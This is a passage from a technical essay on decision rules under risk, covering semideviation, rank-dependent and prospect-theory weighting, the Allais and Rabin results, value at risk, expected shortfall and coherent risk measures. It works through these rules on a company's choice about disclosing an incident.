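For the company, the scores with $\lambda = 1$ are 4.06 million for Secret, 6.28 million for Partial and 6.76 million for Publish. This is the same order as for the mean loss, even though $\lambda$ is as high as the guarantee allows. If losses cannot be negative, the absolute semideviation is never larger than the mean, so the score is at most twice the mean. Secret has a mean of 2.56 million and could never score more than 5.12 million, even if all of that mean came from a tiny chance of losing billions. Publish could never score less than 6.40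 million, so a director who fears bankruptcy enough to publish cannot express her view within this rule.

The absolute semideviation can also be the same for outcomes with very different extremes, as another of Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's examples shows. One outcome is equally likely to be 20 or −20. The other has a 98% chance of being zero, a 1% chance of being 1,000 and a 1% chance of being −1,000. Both have a mean of zero and an absolute semideviation of 10, so they tie for every $\lambda$, although every risk-averse person would prefer the first. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend breaking such ties by choosing the outcome with the smaller standard deviation.

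They prove the same guarantee for the standard semideviation, which squares the amounts above the mean before averaging them and then takes the square root. Squaring gives the largest losses more influence. With $\lambda = 1$, the company's scores become 7.54 million for Publish, 10.02 million for Partial and 10.05 million for Secret. Both semideviations satisfy the dominance test, but they lead to different decisions about whether to publish, so the manager still has to decide how much a very large loss should count. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extends the guarantee to semideviations based on higher powers.

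Even the ordinary standard deviation is consistent with second-order dominance if $\lambda$ is small enough for the options being compared. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that any $\lambda$ below 1/*h* is small enough when losses never fall more than *h* standard deviations below their mean. In the manager's case, avoiding the loss of 10 million is an outcome three standard deviations below the mean of 9 million, so the limit is one third. The limit is much lower when an option has a small chance of a very good outcome.

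In practice, the choice between the two measures may matter little to investors. If returns are symmetric about their mean, the standard semideviation is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt2$, so switching between them only rescales $\lambda$. Cesarone and colleagues compared seventeen strategies using the shares in the Dow Jones and Nasdaq-100 indexes. Replacing the standard deviation with the semideviation made no significant difference to the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. But the Sharpe ratio also penalises good surprises, so it is not an ideal test of a measure designed to ignore them.

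### An application to medical guidelines

A guideline committee faces a similar problem when it knows the average benefit of a treatment only roughly. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, propose a rule for committees that want to penalise this uncertainty. A network meta-analysis combines trials of different treatments so that all of them can be compared, even those that no trial has tested against each other. Let *D* be how much better a treatment works than a reference such as a placebo, so that larger values are better. A committee that looked only at the expected benefit would accept the treatment if E(*D*) were at least zero. The loss-adjusted rule requires

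$$E(D) - E(\max(0,-D)) \ge 0$$

The second term is the expected harm from choosing the treatment when the reference is better. E(*D*) already includes this harm once, so the rule counts it twice. This makes it an expected-utility rule with a utility line twice as steep below zero as above it, so it is consistent with second-order dominance. The absolute semideviation has a similar form but is measured from each option's own mean instead of a fixed reference.

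Treatments that pass must also come close enough to the best one. Let *G* be the gap in benefit between the best treatment and the one under review, and let *T* be the smallest gap that matters clinically. The committee recommends the treatment if

$$E(G) + E(\max(0,\,G-T)) \le T$$

Ades and colleagues applied both steps to ten analyses from guidelines by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England. Their rule recommended zero to three fewer treatments than using expected benefits alone, with a median of two fewer. In the analysis of ways to stop smoking, the first step changed nothing because most treatments were so clearly better than a placebo that the expected harm was negligible. The second step reduced the number of recommended treatments from six to five.

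The penalty is mild. For a normally distributed benefit with a mean of 1, the standard deviation has to reach 2.3 before the penalty halves the score, and 3.6 before it reduces the score to zero. But the rule avoids a fault of the GRADE method, which accepts a treatment only if its benefit very probably exceeds a threshold. With a required probability of 97.5%, the GRADE method excluded the treatment with the highest expected benefit in three of the ten analyses.

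Ades and colleagues note that a body making very many decisions can, like an insurer, reasonably ignore this kind of uncertainty, while a patient who decides once has more reason to be cautious. They also see it as an advantage that their rule requires no arbitrary parameter. But counting harm twice, rather than three or four times, is itself a choice of parameter, and it could decide the company's case. With Publish as the reference and independent losses, Secret has an expected benefit of 3.84 million and an expected harm of 1.34 million. Its score of 2.50 million passes the first step, and it would fail only if the manager subtracted the expected harm about 2.9 times instead of once.

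## Rank-dependent rules, which reweight probabilities

Expected utility and the mean-risk rules use probabilities unchanged, so a manager expresses caution through a steeper disutility curve or a larger penalty for spread. Under a rank-dependent rule, she can instead exaggerate the chances of large losses, for example by treating a 4% chance of a leak as if it were 20%. Economists developed such rules because people's choices often violate the independence axiom.

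### Allais's two choices

Allais described two choices between prizes, which *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) states in dollars. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

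No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Taking the certain million then means that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

But someone who prefers a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million must have $0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$.

Both choices amount to a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. On tickets 1 to 11, she chooses both times between 1 million on all eleven and 5 million on ten of them, with nothing on the other. Under independence, she should ignore the other 89 tickets, but many people don't. When those tickets pay 1 million, the one losing ticket is the only thing that keeps the 5 million option from guaranteeing her at least 1 million.

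Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky popularised a similar pair of choices in 1979. In the first, 80% of their subjects preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, which divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, and Allais's reversal the common consequence effect.

### Small bets and large ones

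In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin found a different problem with expected utility. Suppose a risk-averse person would refuse an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, however rich she was. Rabin proved that, under expected utility, she must then refuse an even chance of winning any amount or losing 1,000 dollars.

The proof takes only a few steps. Her refusal means that the next 110 dollars add no more utility than her last 100 dollars did, so a dollar's average value falls by at least a eleventh. The same is true after she has gained 110 dollars, and again after she has gained 220. The value of each further 110 dollars therefore shrinks at least as fast as the terms of a geometric series:

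$$1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots = 11$$

Any gain, however large, is worth at most 11 times as much to her as her last 100 dollars. Each dollar she loses matters more than the one before, and by the same reasoning, losing 1,000 dollars matters to her more than 14 times as much as losing the first 100.

In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes the theorem as strong evidence that a curved utility function cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Under a rank-dependent rule, a person can refuse the small bet without refusing the large one. If her utility is linear but she gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of only 45%, she refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110, but will risk 1,000 dollars to win more than about 1,222.

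However, rank-dependent rules satisfy first-order dominance. Mu and colleagues' result about background risk therefore implies that such a rule explains her refusal only if she considers the bet separately from her other risks.

### Reweighting exceedance probabilities

The simplest way to reweight probabilities is to change each one separately, but this can make a better option look worse. Suppose the manager replaces every probability *p* with $\sqrt p$ and adds up the weighted losses. Secret's score is 0.98 × 1 + 0.2 × 40, or 8.98 million. Now suppose half of all leaks would cost 39 million instead of 40 million. Secret is now better, but its score rises to 12.15 million, because two 2% chances get a combined weight of 0.28, while one 4% chance gets 0.2.

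Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory had this problem. To fix it, they assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating the rest. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) report in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* that most economists find this fix unsatisfactory. Reweighting each probability separately can also greatly overvalue a lottery. Wakker (2023) gives an example in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes, all just above 1 and each with a 1% chance. With standard estimates of the weights, separate reweighting values this lottery at 6.9, more than six times its best prize.

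John Quiggin, an Australian economist, solved the problem in 1982 by reweighting cumulative probabilities. For losses, this means applying a distortion function *g* to each exceedance probability. The function increases from *g*(0) = 0 to *g*(1) = 1, and the manager minimises

$$d(0) + \int_0^\infty d'(x)\,g\big(P(L > x)\big)\,dx$$

If *g*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is expected disutility. If the disutility curve *d* is a straight line, the rule gives the area under the distorted exceedance curve, in euros. Because *g* is increasing, it preserves the order of the exceedance probabilities at every loss level, so the rule respects first-order dominance. If *g* is also concave and *d* is convex, the rule respects second-order dominance.

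The weight of a loss is the distorted chance of losing at least that much, minus the distorted chance of losing more. It depends on how the loss ranks among the others, which gives the rule its name. With $g(p) = \sqrt p$, Partial's 19% chance of losing 12 million has a weight of $\sqrt{0.20} - \sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.35. If 12 million were the worst possible loss, the same 19% would have a weight of 0.44.

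This also accounts for Allais's choices. For gains, let *w* distort the chance of winning at least a given amount. Some utility function then fits both choices whenever

$$1 - w(0.99) > w(0.11) - w(0.10)$$

Going from 99% to certainty must matter more than going from 10% to 11%. Under a square-root distortion of the chance of falling short, the first increase has a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.005. Someone who weights probabilities this way will make both of Allais's choices if 5 million dollars is worth between 1.10 and 2.95 times as much to her as 1 million.

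### Scores for Publish, Partial and Secret

The table gives the three options' scores, in millions of euros, under three distortion functions with linear disutility. The second column shows the sure loss that the manager finds as bad as a 50% chance of losing 10 million.

| Distortion | Even chance of 10 or 0 | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p^{0.8}$ | 5.74 | 6.63 | 5.71 | 3.97 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
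| $p^{0.65}$ | 6.37 | 6.90 | 7.42 | 5.81 | Secret, Publish, Partial |
| $p^{0.5}$ | 7.07 | 7.26 | 10.27 | 8.80 | Publish, Secret, Partial |

For Secret, the company loses 1 million whatever happens and has a 4% chance of losing a further 39 million. The square root of 4% is 20%, so the last row gives 1 + 0.2 × 39, or 8.80.

Publish ranks first once the exponent falls below about 0.58. At that point the manager finds the even chance as bad as a sure loss of 6.7 million. The figure was 5.75 million for the exponential curves and 8 million for the rule that adds a multiple of the standard deviation. How a director should treat a 4% chance of disaster therefore depends on which rule the analyst uses, as well as on her answer about an even gamble.

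### Three versions of the rule

The Israeli economist Menahem Yaari published a version with linear utility, the dual theory, in 1987. In expected utility theory, risk aversion and the declining value of extra money are the same thing, but Yaari separated them. In his theory, every euro counts equally and all risk aversion comes from distorting the probabilities, so doubling every loss doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

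Linear utility also leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Suppose an insurer offers to cover any share of the extra 39 million that a leak would cost, for 10% of the amount covered. A manager who weights probabilities by their square root treats the chance of a leak as 20%, so she insures the whole amount. One who uses $p^{0.8}$ treats it as 7.6% and buys nothing. The expected-utility manager with the quadratic curve $(x/50)^2$ would insure about 82%, because each further million of cover helps her less than the one before.

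In the 1990s the actuary Shaun Wang used distortion functions to set insurance premiums. An insurer can divide a policy into thin layers, each paying one euro if the loss exceeds a certain level. The expected payout on a layer is its exceedance probability *p*, and Wang's premium is *g*(*p*). If *g* is the square root, a layer with a 20% chance of paying costs 2.2 times its expected payout, and one with a 1% chance costs 10 times. The scores in the table are premiums of this kind, so an insurer using the square root would charge 10.27 million to cover all the losses from Partial.

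Wang later proposed the distortion

$$g(p) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \lambda\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a normally distributed loss, the premium is the mean plus $\lambda$ standard deviations, the same as under the mean-risk rule. But it avoids that rule's mistake of preferring a sure loss of 10 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of escaping it. With $\lambda = 1$, the gamble scores 9.89 million and the sure loss 10 million. The company's options score 7.56 million for Publish, 9.83 million for Secret and 11.14 million for Partial.

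Every concave distortion gives an infinite score to a loss with an infinite mean, because the distorted probabilities are at least as high as the original ones. The square-root distortion also gives an infinite score to a Pareto loss with a tail index between 1 and 2, although the mean of that loss is finite. Expected shortfall, also a distortion rule, gives the same Pareto loss a finite score.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's method in cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and each further unit of either matters a little less. They also overweight small chances of extreme outcomes and underweight large ones. This could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets.

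With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses, a typical person would find Secret as bad as a sure loss of 4.0 million, Partial as bad as 5.6 million and Publish as bad as 6.7 million, so she would keep the incident secret. She treats a 4% chance as about 10%, but her disutility curve flattens as losses grow, so the size of the largest loss bothers her less than it would bother a risk-averse manager.

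### Do the weights depend on rank?

Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) cite a large body of evidence that people's attitudes to risk depend non-linearly on probabilities. It is less clear that the weights depend on rank, a hypothesis Bernheim and Sprenger tested directly.

One of their lotteries paid 24 dollars with probability 30%, 18 dollars with probability 30% and a third amount, *X*, with probability 40%. They added 5 dollars to the 24-dollar prize and asked how much of the 18-dollar prize the subject would give up in return. The answer measures the weight of the 24-dollar prize relative to the 18-dollar prize. The 24-dollar prize is the middle one if *X* is 30 dollars or more and the best one if *X* is 23 dollars or less. Under cumulative prospect theory, this change of rank should alter the weight and therefore the answer.

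On average, subjects would give up 4.34 dollars when *X* was the best prize and 4.32 dollars when it was not. Across three sets of probabilities, the change in rank altered this amount by between −3% and +3%, whereas conventional estimates of cumulative prospect theory predicted a fall of 22 to 46%. But the same subjects responded strongly to changes in the probabilities themselves, so they did not weight outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility requires.

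If people weight each probability separately, they should overvalue lotteries that split one prize into two slightly different ones. Bernheim and Sprenger found instead that splitting a prize made subjects value the lottery less. They suggest that people dislike complexity and prefer lotteries with fewer outcomes.

Wakker objects that the subjects had to make too many choices over sums too small to matter. He also thinks they may have ignored *X* because it appeared in both options. He cites an experiment he published with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg in 2007, which changed prizes by at least 20 euros and mostly supported rank dependence. But in that experiment, the weights sometimes changed when the ranks did not, which contradicts the theory more directly.

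Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, had already repeated the test online with 697 people in seven versions. Some versions multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16, and in some questions the two options had no prize in common. On average, changes in rank altered the answers by 3% or less. In one version with real payments and an increase of 20 dollars instead of 5, rank made a difference of about 15%, but in the opposite direction to what cumulative prospect theory predicts. These results answer much of the objection about small sums, although the questions with the largest prizes were hypothetical.

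These results weaken the case that rank dependence describes how people choose. They don't affect Quiggin's reason for using it, which was to avoid choosing dominated options. A company can want a rule with that property even if its employees don't weight probabilities by rank.

### Could noise explain the common ratio effect?

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this noise can create an apparent common ratio effect even among people who follow expected utility. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the same amount of noise changes more answers. If 80% choose the certain prize in the first pair, and the noise is normally distributed and constant in size, about 58% would choose the corresponding option in the second pair.

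McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices. In one task, people named the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble. In the matching task, both options had proportionally smaller chances of winning, and people again named the amount that made the options equally good. Under expected utility the two amounts should be equal, apart from random errors that should cancel out on average. The researchers found no systematic common ratio preference.

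Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the errors need not cancel, because noise in utility becomes lopsided when people convert it into money, unless they are exactly risk-neutral. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to check whether the majority switches sides between the two pairs of options. In most models, noise alone can bring a majority closer to half but cannot reverse it. Kahneman and Tversky's results pass this stricter test, since 80% chose the certain prize but only 35% chose the corresponding option in the second pair.

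Echenique and Tserenjigmid found such a reversal in 41% of 143 earlier experiments and the opposite reversal in 7%. In the 2024 data, each occurred in 10% of cases. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prizes and probabilities. In a simulation of someone who followed prospect theory, only 383 of 3,645 combinations produced a common ratio effect, because in most of the others one option was clearly better. The effect appears to be real, but only when the options are similar in value.

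The 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues covered a wider range. They asked 2,102 people about 20 combinations of probabilities, including problems like these:

1. 27 dollars for certain, or a 90% chance of 35 dollars.
2. 27 dollars for certain, or a 90% chance of 27 dollars and a 9% chance of 35 dollars.
3. A 10% chance of 27 dollars, or a 9% chance of 35 dollars.

Comparing answers to problems 1 and 3 can reveal the common ratio effect, and comparing answers to problems 2 and 3 can reveal Allais's common consequence effect. The gamble in problem 2 is a mixture of the two options in problem 1, so comparing the two problems shows whether people like mixtures. For probabilities close to the classic ones, the common ratio and common consequence effects both appeared. Over much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest, the common consequence effect was reversed, and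 people were attracted to mixtures. This combination was the most common individual pattern, at 15% of observations, but none of the leading alternatives to expected utility predicts it.

A manager who uses the square root would dislike such mixtures. A coin toss between Publish and Secret would score 9.91 million, which is worse than either option alone. Under expected utility, a mixture always ranks between its components.

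### Do people reweight probabilities because the arithmetic is hard?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns depend on risk. He asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for certain, which is exactly $2.50. People misvalued the mirrors in the same ways as the lotteries, and often by as much. Those who made the largest errors with one tended to do so with the other. On this evidence, much apparent probability weighting comes from the difficulty of combining several numbers into one.

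Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed his data in 2025, in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that the similarity between mirrors and lotteries came from the 75% of subjects who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These subjects chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as subjects in earlier studies. The remaining 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly.

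Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, answered that he was asking what causes the behaviour prospect theory describes, not proposing to replace the theory with complexity. He also objected that the reanalysis relied on medians, which he considered unstable and unrepresentative. Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] "Complexity" 2*, defended using them. The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute all probability weighting to complexity, but people who misunderstand a question, possibly including some board members, can still make the errors Oprea describes.

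A company should not build a computational mistake into its decision rule, so it helps to know which choices are mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways to identify them. They looked for specific misconceptions, asked people how confident they were, and checked whether the same pattern appeared in related tasks with a correct answer, as Oprea had done. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

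### Can it be rational to reweight probabilities?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that some people's considered values require reweighting. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais paradox: give up expected utility, call the common choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices no longer conflict with the theory. Buchak takes the first. In risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in 2013, a rational person has utilities, probabilities and a third attitude, a risk function *r*, which expresses how much the person cares about improving the worst outcomes compared with the best.

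As M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, Buchak applies *r* to the probability of getting at least each of an act's possible utilities, $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_k$:

$$u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} r\big(P(u \ge u_j)\big)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

Mathematically, this is Quiggin's rule with the person's own probabilities. A common example is $r(p) = p^2$, which gives an improvement with probability 1/2 a weight of only 1/4. For a company with linear disutility, the score is then the expected value of the larger of two independent draws from the loss distribution. The scores are 4.06 million for Secret, 6.36 million for Partial and 6.76 million for Publish. The score cannot exceed twice the mean loss, so a director with this risk function could not justify publishing without also having a curved disutility function.

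Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The remedy is again to describe the outcomes more fully, this time including the risk the decision-maker took. Losing 40 million after choosing Secret may then be worse than losing the same amount after a safer choice.

The arithmetic always works. The square-root rule gives the leak a weight of 0.2, five times its probability, so we can assign the leak a disutility of 5 × 40, or 200. Losing 1 million without a leak gets a weight of 0.8, so its disutility is 0.8 ÷ 0.96, or 0.83. Expected disutility is then

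$$0.04 \times 200 + 0.96 \times 0.83 = 8.80$$

which is the same as the rank-dependent score.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that people who follow her theory are rational and that expected utility does not capture their preferences. Redescribing those preferences as expected utility makes the disutility of a 40 million loss depend on the rest of the act, so an analyst can no longer measure it once with a standard gamble and use it for every option. The analyst must know the rank-dependent score before working out the disutilities, so the redescription gives the manager no practical help. It does show that the two sides can agree on which option to choose while disagreeing about why it is better.

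Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, consider expected utility too restrictive but also object to Buchak's theory. They think that someone who finds two options equally good should not mind tossing a coin between them, and Buchak's theory allows her to mind. For example, the manager marks down the coin toss between Publish and Secret for its randomness, even though each possible result is an option she could have chosen directly.

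### Choosing a rule for an organisation

A company cannot get a defensible rule just by copying what people do. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that a typical person would keep the incident secret, partly because people become less sensitive to each additional million as losses grow. That reason is hard to defend to customers or creditors. A board that adopts a distortion should choose a concave one, so that its ranking never contradicts a preference shared by all risk-averse managers, and should fix the distortion before seeing the options.

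It must also accept that irrelevant possibilities can change its decision. With the square root, the manager prefers Publish to Secret. Suppose she then learns of a separate problem that has a 50% chance of bringing the total loss to 50 million whatever she does. Publish now scores 37.25 million and Secret 36.19 million, so she switches to Secret. If she later learns that the problem will not occur, she switches back to Publish. This kind of inconsistency matters most for decisions made in stages. A manager using expected utility would have kept the same preference throughout.

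The board also has to decide which losses to include. With the company's other results included, modelled as a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 25 million, Secret first-order dominated both alternatives. Every rank-dependent rule with a finite score then ranks Secret first, including the square root, which favours Publish for the incident alone. Two departments could apply the same rule and reach opposite decisions if one looked only at the incident and the other at the whole company.

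Distortion rules make most sense for an organisation, such as an insurer, that needs to set a price and wants to charge more for covering rare losses without asking about anybody's utility. A company worried about exhausting its 30 million in the bank can instead express that worry directly with a disutility curve that rises sharply at 30 million, without distorting any probabilities. With a straight disutility line, the thirty-first million of a leak would add no more to the score than the twenty-ninth, because both have the same 4% chance of being lost.

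## Value at risk, expected shortfall and coherent risk measures

Banks and insurers usually express the risk of running out of money as an amount of capital. A risk measure assigns each loss distribution the amount a firm should hold against it. The company can rank its options by the capital they need, preferring the one that needs the least, or rule out any option that needs more than the 30 million euros it has in the bank.

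### Two measures of the worst cases

Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is another name for the 95% quantile, the smallest amount that covers the loss with a probability of at least 95%. Expected shortfall (ES), also known as conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If $\alpha$ now stands for the level instead of the tail index,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_q(L)\,dq$$

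For Secret, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which the story leaks and another 1% in which it does not. The average loss in those cases is (0.04 × 40 + 0.01 × 1) ÷ 0.05, or 32.2 million. For Partial it is (0.01 × 50 + 0.04 × 12) ÷ 0.05, or 19.6 million. The table gives both measures at five levels, in millions of euros.

| Level | VaR: Publish | VaR: Partial | VaR: Secret | ES: Publish | ES: Partial | ES: Secret |
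|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| 95% | 10 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 19.6 | 32.2 |
| 97.5% | 10 | 12 | 40 | 10 | 27.2 | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 12 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 99.5% | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

At the 95% level, Secret is the best option by VaR and the worst by ES. A 4% chance of a leak does not affect the 95% VaR. But if the manager raised her estimate of that chance from 4.9% to 5.1%, the VaR would rise from 1 million to 40 million, and the ES only from 39.2 million to 40 million.

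Publish has the lowest ES at every level above about 77%. Partial has a lower ES than Secret between about 89.3% and 98.6%, and a higher ES outside that range. Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that one distribution second-order dominates another only if its ES is no higher at any level. The crossings therefore confirm that neither Partial nor Secret dominates the other.

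### Coherence and diversification

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and used the word "coherent" for measures that have them all. For losses, the properties are:

1. Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every state of the world, it needs at least as much capital.
2. Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of 1 million raises the capital by 1 million.
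3. Positive homogeneity: doubling every possible loss doubles the capital.
4. Subadditivity: two losses together need no more capital than the sum of what they need separately.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose the company has two subsidiaries, and each keeps quiet about its own incident. If the leaks are independent, the total loss is 2 million (92.16%), 41 million (7.68%) or 80 million (0.16%). If a single whistleblower knows about both incidents, the total is 2 million (96%) or 80 million (4%). The table gives the capital at the 95% level, in millions of euros.

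| Situation | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| One subsidiary | 1 | 32.2 |
| Two subsidiaries, independent leaks | 41 | 42.2 |
| Two subsidiaries, one whistleblower | 2 | 64.4 |

Under VaR, each subsidiary needs only 1 million of capital, but the group needs 41 million when the leaks are independent. The group could cut this to 2 million by giving one disgruntled employee access to both files. Under ES, the group needs less capital than the two subsidiaries need separately when the leaks are independent, and sharing a whistleblower saves no capital.

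VaR is, however, subadditive for normally distributed losses at any level of at least 50%. At the 95% level, for example, the VaR of a normal loss is its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Föllmer and Weber note that the same result holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions.

Subadditivity is a doubtful requirement for losses with an infinite mean. With the earlier distribution $P(L > x) = 1/x$, the 95% VaR is 20 for one loss and about 43.5 for the sum of two independent ones, above the limit of 40 that subadditivity would impose. Since pooling such losses leaves each participant worse off, a measure that showed pooling as reducing risk would be misleading.

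### Finding the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall

A manager who wants to minimise ES does not have to find the worst 5% of cases first. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates VaR and minimises ES at the same time. It relies on the formula

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{E(\max(L-t,\,0))}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

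The expectation is the stop-loss value used to test for second-order dominance. We can think of *t* as a reserve that the manager sets aside. At the 95% level, the manager also pays a penalty of 20 euros for every euro by which the loss exceeds the reserve. Adding a euro to the reserve costs one euro and reduces the expected penalty by $P(L>t)/(1-\alpha)$, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of exceeding the reserve is above 5%. The best reserve is therefore the VaR, and the expected total cost with that reserve is the ES. For Secret, a reserve of 1 million gives 1 + 0.04 × 39 ÷ 0.05, or 32.2 million, while a reserve of 12 million gives 34.4 million.

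The formula is most useful for investors who can divide their money among many assets. Suppose an investor has *N* equally likely scenarios, and her loss in scenario *j* is $L_j(w)$ if she holds the assets in proportions *w*. She then solves

$$\min_{w,\,t,\,u}\; t + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{j=1}^N u_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_j \ge L_j(w) - t,\;\; u_j \ge 0$$

Each $u_j$ is the excess over the reserve in one scenario. If losses are proportional to holdings, the problem is linear, and standard software can solve it with thousands of scenarios. Minimising VaR is much harder, because a small change in the portfolio can change which scenario is at the 95% mark, and the search can get stuck at a portfolio that is better than similar portfolios but far from the best. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that a portfolio with a low ES must have a low VaR, since ES is never less than VaR.

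### Expected shortfall as a distortion rule

ES belongs to the family of rank-dependent rules. It is the area under the exceedance curve after applying the distortion function

$$g(p) = \min\left(\frac{p}{1-\alpha},\,1\right)$$

At the 95% level, this multiplies every exceedance probability by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Secret's 4% chance of losing a further 39 million becomes 80%, so its expected shortfall is again 1 + 0.8 × 39 = 32.2 million. VaR is also a distortion rule, but its function jumps from 0 to 1 just above 5%, so it is not concave. Föllmer and Weber explain that a distortion rule is coherent only if its function is concave.

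Someone who uses the ES distortion to choose between actions has an extreme attitude to risk. She would pay up to 31.2 million to insure against the extra loss from a leak, although that loss averages only 1.56 million. She also treats any chance of 5% or more as a certainty, so she finds a 5% chance of losing 40 million, with no loss otherwise, as bad as losing 40 million for sure.

Spectral risk measures, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, allow a less extreme attitude. They are weighted averages of the VaR at all levels, in which a larger loss never gets a lower weight than a smaller one. Every spectral measure is a mixture of ES at different levels. It is also a distortion rule with a concave function. The square-root rule from earlier is one example.

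A simple case gives weight *w* to the 95% ES and the remaining weight to the mean. For the company, Secret ranks first when *w* is below about 0.126, Partial when it is between 0.126 and 0.174, and Publish when it is higher. Partial never ranked first when the manager added a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, but it can here because its worst 5% of cases are mostly losses of 12 million, which keeps its ES well below Secret's. At a weight of 0.174, the manager considers a 50% chance of losing 10 million as bad as a sure loss of 5.9 million, so a manager can choose Publish without being unusually averse to everyday risks.

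### The worst case over a set of distributions

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure has a second description, its dual form. There is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions over the states of the world such that

$$\rho(L) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q(L)$$

The capital is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. Any measure of this form is subadditive, because the distribution that maximizes the expected total of two losses can't give either loss a higher expected value than that loss's own maximum over the set.

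For 95% ES, the set contains every distribution that makes no event more than 20 times as likely as the manager thinks it is. The worst of these for Secret raises the chance of a leak from 4% to 80%. For Partial, it raises the chance of losing 50 million from 1% to 20% and assigns the other 80% to a loss of 12 million, which gives an expected loss of 19.6 million. For Publish, it makes the loss of 10 million certain. A manager who is unsure of her probabilities could instead choose the set to reflect her evidence, though how large it should be is a separate question.

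Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four properties. A position that needs no extra capital would still need none at a thousand times the size, even if a bank could never sell so much without driving down the price. Convex risk measures drop this property. They require only that a blend of two positions needs no more capital than the corresponding blend of their separate requirements. Their dual form is

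$$\rho(L) = \max_Q \left\{E_Q(L) - c(Q)\right\}$$

where *c*(*Q*) is a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero for some distributions and infinite for all others.

### Risk measures that are expected utility

The entropic risk measure uses relative entropy as its penalty, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The maximum then has a simple formula:

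$$\rho(L) = \max_Q \left\{E_Q(L) - \frac{1}{a}\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\right\} = \frac{1}{a}\ln E(e^{aL})$$

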